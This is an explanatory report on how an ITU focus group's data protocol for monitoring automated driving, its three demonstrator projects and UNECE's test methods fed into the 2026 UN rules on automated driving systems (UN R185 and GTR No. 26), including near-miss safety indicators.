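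Because of the confidence requirement, the indicator also depends on the accuracy of the car's sensors. If the sideways measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the other distances are certain, the probability that the true gap is under 1 metre is about 98%, and the indicator is FALSE. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the probability falls to 84% and the indicator is TRUE, so the car with the worse sensors reports the same pass as safe.

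The missing minimum values are a bigger problem because the group's central aim was a universal threshold for AI drivers. The final specification puts metrics and thresholds outside its scope and leaves them to future standards and regulations.

### The three demonstrators

FGAI4AD-03, approved at the same meeting, was originally going to cover trials of the protocol. It instead describes three existing projects that monitor automated driving, and contains no test of the protocol. ITU attributes the change to "practical reasons".

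CETRAN, a test centre for autonomous vehicles in Singapore, provided the most measurements. Its engineers fitted a small Mitsubishi electric car with a laser scanner and satellite positioning, and ran the perception software from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. A human drove the car. The engineers used Apollo's list of nearby objects to rate the risk each one posed, from 1 (very safe) to 4 (high risk).

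The rating depends on the type of encounter. If two paths cross, the engineers calculate when the car and the other road user would each reach the crossing point. A difference of more than 3 seconds is rated very safe, and one below 1.5 seconds is rated high risk unless the car is still far enough away to react. The engineers then adjust the rating for the greater vulnerability of pedestrians and cyclists.

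To combine the ratings, the engineers first tried a weighted average. Three pedestrians at level 3 and an object at level 4 gave a result of about 3.1, which hid the most dangerous encounter. They replaced the average with

total risk = highest risk + w × (sum of the other risks)

where the weight w depends on the car's speed and the number of road users nearby. With risks of 4, 2 and 1 and an illustrative weight of 10%, the total is 4.3.

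| CETRAN's drive | Driver | Highest risk | Average risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple simulation of a left turn | Preset path | 4.08 | 1.83 |
| More realistic simulation of a left turn | Apollo | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| Test track | Human | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Public roads, about 25 minutes | Human | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Apollo slowed down for other road users in the simulation, which helps explain its low average. But its version of the scenario had two fewer vehicles and a slower pedestrian, so the comparison with the preset path is imperfect. The averages also obscure differences between drives, since the public-road drive had a much higher peak than the test-track drive but the same average. CETRAN warns against using these summary figures alone.

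CETRAN also staged a version of the Molly problem on its track. In one encounter the driver stopped for a pedestrian, and in another both the driver and the pedestrian were careless. The risk fell when the car stopped, but overall the scores did not differ enough. This is a serious weakness, because such a metric is meant to distinguish careful driving from careless driving.

Apollo's perception errors caused further problems, as it mistook a bus stop for a vehicle and failed to detect some pedestrians or dummies. The data protocol would have the same weakness because it also relies on the car's own list of objects. If the software does not detect Molly, a monitoring program that uses only that list cannot register a near miss with her.

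Roadside cameras can provide an independent record. The Smart Mobility Living Lab in London has more than 300 along 24 kilometres of public road in Greenwich and the Olympic Park. In one project, its staff searched for scenes in which a pedestrian was present and a vehicle braked harder than 5 m/s². They rebuilt these scenes in a simulator for testing automatic emergency braking. Another project produced a list of data that would help reconstruct dangerous events, including speeds, manoeuvres, weather and time to collision. The lab reports no safety scores for automated vehicles, and its method works only where there are cameras.

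COLUMBUSS, in the Netherlands, had the most ambitious plans. Two regional authorities and the company robotTUNER started the project in 2022 with a budget of about €10 million. They planned to begin with "shadow driving", in which the software makes driving decisions but a human controls the bus, and then gradually make the buses more autonomous. They expected to cover more than 2.7 million kilometres in three years.

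The project's safety metric compares the software with human drivers on how well they reduce the risk of a collision. Most of the evidence for it comes from human drivers. In one study, drivers who had taken at least eight simulator lessons with automatic feedback on where they looked had a 36.8% lower accident risk over the previous year than drivers who had taken only road lessons. That supports the simulator as a training tool, but it does not show that the metric can predict accidents when software is driving. The tests of the driving software had taken place in restricted environments.

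Green Dino declared that the software it had built met the expectations from the Molly consultation, although the function for alerting emergency services did not exist yet. Jorrit Kuipers, the main editor of FGAI4AD-03, represented robotTUNER and Green Dino, and robotTUNER had applied for patents on the assessment system. The recommendation to develop this metric into a standard therefore came from people with a commercial interest in it. FGAI4AD-03 does acknowledge, in its discussion of the results, that nobody had a validated method yet and that the three projects had "no proof of their concepts".

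### The handover and the proposed standard

ITU presented FGAI4AD-01 and FGAI4AD-03 at GRVA's session of 23 to 27 January 2023, about four months after the focus group closed. According to the minutes attached to ITU's liaison statement, ITU presented the protocol as a set of data that could help monitor automated driving systems in use, and also covered the three demonstrators. The minutes' paragraph on the presentation mentions no reply from the delegates and no follow-up.

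The group had also tried to turn the protocol into an ITU standard. Its chairman submitted ITU's *Draft A.1 justification for the new work item H.ADSDP-spec* (2022) to Study Group 16 on 17 October 2022. The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the industry alliance TIAA supported the resulting work item, and ITU originally scheduled the Recommendation for December 2023. ITU's work programme still listed it as under study in August 2025, by which time ITU had moved it to Study Group 21 and changed the target to 2025.

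## From test-method guidelines to binding UN rules, 2021 to 2026

While the focus group's data protocol was awaiting approval at ITU, UNECE was turning its own guidelines into regulation. The guidelines describe the New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), which VMAD developed from the car industry's three-pillar proposal of 2018. NATM combines a catalogue of traffic scenarios with virtual tests, track tests, real-world tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and in-service monitoring and reporting. The focus group worked with VMAD's Subgroup 3 on the monitoring part, where the group's ideas had the best chance of reaching the regulation.

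### How the NATM builds up evidence

The scenario catalogue describes traffic situations, such as a child running into the road from behind a parked van, without reference to particular sensors or software, so that it suits any manufacturer's car. According to DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, VMAD wanted to use the catalogue in validating every safety requirement. It should include other people's unsafe behaviour, such as driving the wrong way or crossing suddenly, if this is reasonably foreseeable. DGITM (2023) points out that this does not oblige the car to avoid every such collision. At 50 km/h a car covers two metres in 0.14 seconds, so no system could stop for a child who appears at that distance. A more serious limit is that the catalogue cannot include situations nobody has thought of.

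In a simulator, engineers can vary the child's speed, the distance at which she appears and the speed of the car. Ten values for each give 1,000 versions of the scene, far more than anyone would stage with a dummy. But if the simulated camera picks out the child more clearly than a real one would on a wet evening, the car will pass tests it ought to fail. Engineers can stage a handful of the versions on a test track and compare the car's braking with the simulator's prediction. If the two agree, the other simulated results become more credible, though mainly for conditions close to those on the track.

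Tests in real traffic show how the system copes with people who are not following a script, but they reveal very little about rare accidents. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of none in n kilometres is

e^(−rn)

A system that crashes once every 100,000 km has a 99.5% chance of completing a 500 km test without a crash. To show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below one per million kilometres, a system would have to drive about 3 million km without a crash. These rates are illustrative, but realistic rates also require distances too long for any approval test.

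The audit examines the manufacturer's processes and documents. Auditors might ask whether the engineers identified the hidden child as a hazard, and who can stop a software release when a test fails. They can uncover a careless process even when the test results are good, but they can't rule out a serious fault in the car by checking that the process was careful.

Vehicles in service can supply the missing distance. A thousand cars each driving 100 km a day cover 3 million km in a month, but this evidence arrives after the cars have put the public at risk.

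It is hard to tell when the combined evidence is sufficient. In early 2022 China's expert asked GRVA how to ensure that the combination of pillars was sufficient, and VMAD's Canadian co-chair referred him to the chapter on combining them, according to the minutes attached to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving* (2022). The 2026 rules leave much of this judgment to the manufacturer, who has to argue that the evidence is enough.

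### Subgroup 3 and the focus group

Balcombe (2023), in *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, quotes the NATM's three purposes for in-service monitoring. Data from the field should confirm the level of risk accepted in the pre-sale audit, add new scenarios to the catalogue, and lead to safety recommendations for the whole industry.

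If an empty car hit Molly, the authority would want to know whether such collisions were more common than the manufacturer had predicted, and whether other manufacturers' cars might do the same. A provision that Subgroup 3 discussed in December 2021 gave the purpose of reporting as "the prevention of accidents and incidents and not to attribute blame or liability", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission discussed it under the heading of "just culture", the aviation principle that people report errors more openly if they don't expect to be punished for honest ones. The focus group was also interested in the evidence a court would need.

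The subgroup was already working on monitoring before the two groups met. Its draft text on in-use monitoring dates from November 2020, and in June 2021 the Commission's Joint Research Centre listed potential data elements for it. The subgroup also borrowed heavily from other industries, looking at reporting in aviation, the railways and shipping, and later in the nuclear sector.

In February 2022 the subgroup received a proposal for a workshop to compare the views of VMAD, FRAV and the focus group on monitoring. The workshop took place on 17 and 24 March, and UNECE's group on data recorders (the EDR/DSSAD group) also joined. ITU's presentation is dated 24 March. It is the only paper marked as ITU's among the more than one hundred that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the subgroup between December 2019 and April 2024.

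The workshop could have had some influence, since the subgroup revised its monitoring text on 28 March and again on 11 April. But ITU submitted no amendment, and others had already raised the most obvious points it could have contributed. The Commission, for instance, presented an analysis of near misses on 4 March. VMAD's master document had also grown from 46 to 103 pages before the workshop, and GRVA reconfirmed it in May without modification. If the workshop changed anything, it was more likely the separate NATM guidelines, which were still open to late edits. Balcombe's March 2023 slides present the NATM's purposes under the heading "alignment", which suggests that he was also fitting the protocol to UNECE's text.

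ITU made one more documented remark on monitoring in May 2023, after the focus group had closed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS assessment methods* (2023), ITU's expert told GRVA that FRAV and VMAD should specify who would receive the data they recommended transmitting. Canada's co-chair had just acknowledged that this question was open. OICA's expert objected that the monitoring provisions would require extensive reporting, overlap with the DSSAD and demand data that manufacturers did not have. She noted that a manufacturer may not know how many people a crash injured, although emergency responders do.

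### From guidelines to regulation

WP.29 endorsed the master document and the NATM guidelines in June 2022. Earlier that year, when Sweden asked about work under the 1958 Agreement, GRVA's chair replied that no country had requested a regulation. The European Commission was already using the concepts to draft EU legislation. In June 2023 WP.29 adopted revised guidelines, and GRVA's chair still described the work as "pre-regulatory", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2023).

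That changed in November 2023, when, GlobalAutoRegs reports, GRVA's chair proposed to WP.29 that a new group write both a UN Regulation and a GTR by 2026, based on the work of FRAV and VMAD. Meanwhile, experts from the two older groups merged FRAV's requirements and VMAD's methods into one set of guidelines, WP.29/2024/39. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) records that the new group was turning the monitoring part into draft legal requirements by July 2024. WP.29 endorsed the merged guidelines that November. The regulation was developed directly from the NATM, so a sentence added to the guidelines in 2022 could in principle have been carried over into law.

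GRVA adopted the drafts in January 2026, and WP.29 voted on 24 June to adopt them as UN Regulation No. 185 (UN R185) and GTR No. 26. UN R185 covers cars, buses, trucks and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). WP.29 also amended roughly 90 existing regulations to accommodate automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. Unlike UN R157, the new framework can therefore cover an unoccupied car like the one that hits Molly.

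The June vote approved a draft of UN R185, which then went to the UN Secretary-General. He notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, according to United Nations (2026). It enters into force on the day of its adoption, so no earlier than the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for UN R185. Any party can also stay out by objecting, or delay by declaring that it will not apply the regulation from the date it enters into force.

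Under mutual recognition, it matters who supervises a car after approval. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive the vehicles. The UK's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that had granted the approval.

The vote alone made GTR No. 26 a Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement should start a process to incorporate all or part of the regulation, or give written reasons if it cannot. The United States has so far asked for public comments, and in July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. China told GRVA that its national regulation would build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions.

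### What manufacturers must show and record

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. The safety case is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it was designed for. The manufacturer might claim, for example, that a car travelling at up to 50 km/h can handle children crossing residential streets. It would have to explain why its simulations, track tests and road data support this, and what risk remains.

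The safety management system covers how the manufacturer keeps that argument valid. For example, if cars on the road brake late for children, the manufacturer has to notice, decide on a fix, and check that the software update does not cause a new problem. Auditors examine this system throughout the product's life.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, welcomed both requirements in its comments on the draft GTR but warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent review. That risk is greater under US self-certification than under UN R185's type approval. Even so, in a paper submitted in September 2026, the UK found that UN R185 contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them.

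The system also has to obey traffic rules, many of which are not posted on signs. In November 2024, ITU proposed that WP.29 support a repository of these unsigned rules, such as default speed limits and rules on priority. It would have given developers one place to look up each country's rules. The proposal fits the focus group's earlier concern about rules that differ across borders, but a repository would only document the differences.

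After a vehicle enters service, the authorities receive three kinds of report, according to Consumer Reports: a prompt notification of critical occurrences, a short-term report on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Consumer Reports also wanted US reports to cover whether the system had left its intended operating conditions, whether a remote operator was involved, and how far the cars had driven. The distance matters because four crashes could be a terrible record over a short distance but an excellent one over a long distance. In the organization's nationally representative survey of January 2026, 89% of Americans wanted companies to be required to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. That is firmer evidence of public demand than the focus group's own consultation, although respondents were again asked without any mention of cost.

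The DSSAD has a broader purpose under the new rules than under UN R157, where it mainly shows who was driving. In September 2022 GRVA agreed that it should primarily record data for evaluating overall safety and identify when the system was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022). Courts might also use the data, but that was not the aim. The exact data to record was among the last matters GRVA settled before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the recorder group made the table entry on visual images "Mandatory" and filled in a blank field about the triggering event.

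### The focus group's proposals in the final rules

| The focus group wanted | Outcome | What the rules have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common performance threshold | Partly adopted | A common benchmark driver, but no common measurement |
| Detection of a collision, followed by a stop | Partly adopted | A collision is a reason to stop; duties after the stop remain unclear |
| A record of other road users | Partly adopted | Images, rather than the software's list of objects |
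| Near-miss reporting | Partly adopted | Reports on significant as well as critical occurrences; indicators still under study |
| A shared data format | Left out | Work on recorder formats has only begun |

"Partly adopted" refers to what the rules contain, not to where that content came from. No speaker in the minutes of January, March and May 2026 credits ITU or the focus group. France thanked the co-chairs, secretaries, ambassadors and other stakeholders, and Canada traced the work back to UNECE groups of a decade earlier. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* names WP.29's framework document and the merged guidelines as the foundations of the draft.

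The rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's guidance document lets manufacturers choose how to make this comparison, provided they explain their choice and allow for national differences. They could simulate a reference driver in each scenario, or check whether the system behaves as careful drivers do, for instance in the distance it keeps. The guidance does not presume that either approach is better, and manufacturers may combine them. It calls for care in choosing data about human drivers, which matters because a system can more easily appear safe when compared with a population that includes drunk drivers.

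Consumer Reports objected that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. I find this a convincing criticism of the benchmark on its own, since two manufacturers could meet it in ways that nobody can compare. But a single number would have required a validated metric, and the focus group had not found one either. GRVA submitted the guidance document to WP.29 for its November 2026 session.

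A UK paper of September 2026 lists collisions among the reasons for a "mitigated risk condition", the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue. It leaves open what obligations follow. These would matter a great deal to Molly, because the public expected the car to alert someone as well as stop. A new UNECE group on event data recorders, which was due to meet for the first time on 30 November, may help vehicles detect collisions. Current triggers can miss a collision with a pedestrian, and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's proposed mandate includes more sensitive ones.

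The mandatory images have one clear advantage over the focus group's protocol: a camera image could show Molly even if the software never detected her. It could not show whether the software had recognised her or what it expected her to do, and it is of little use if the event that triggers the recording never registers. An investigator would really want both. (UNECE has not finished deciding who counts as a road user. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.)

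Near misses are harder to regulate because somebody has to define them. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible safety indicators, including time to collision and distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead), according to GlobalAutoRegs. The test used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of everyday human driving. The Commission measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random crash gets a more dangerous score than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.883 for distance headway and 0.832 for time to collision.

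Those scores are respectable, but the indicator would make a poor alarm because nearly all its warnings would be false. If the ratings for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, an indicator with an AUC of 0.883 that catches 80% of crashes also flags 20% of normal driving. Suppose one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash. In a million stretches, the indicator would catch 80 of the 100 crashes and raise about 200,000 false alarms. It could still be useful for comparing fleets or spotting a trend after a software update.

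Measuring the gap to the vehicle ahead also doesn't help with a child who crosses from the side, and the results come from human drivers. Even so, the Commission has tested its indicators on real crashes, which the focus group never did with its SafeDistanceIndicator. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to field data. Monitoring is on the agenda for the second-phase drafting group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

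UNECE could hardly have required the focus group's data format, because ITU had not approved it. Subgroup 3 drafted common templates for manufacturers' reports in 2022 and 2023, but a common template does not make the data inside different cars comparable. The new recorder group's proposed mandate includes data formats, and in September 2026 GRVA set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios.

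Driving technology may be moving away from the protocol's main assumption, that a system keeps a list of surrounding objects that can be exported. In October 2026 Japan asked UNECE's ADS group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, and warned that their opacity makes it hard to find the cause of an accident. An end-to-end model may not keep such a list, and its developers would then have to build one for investigators.
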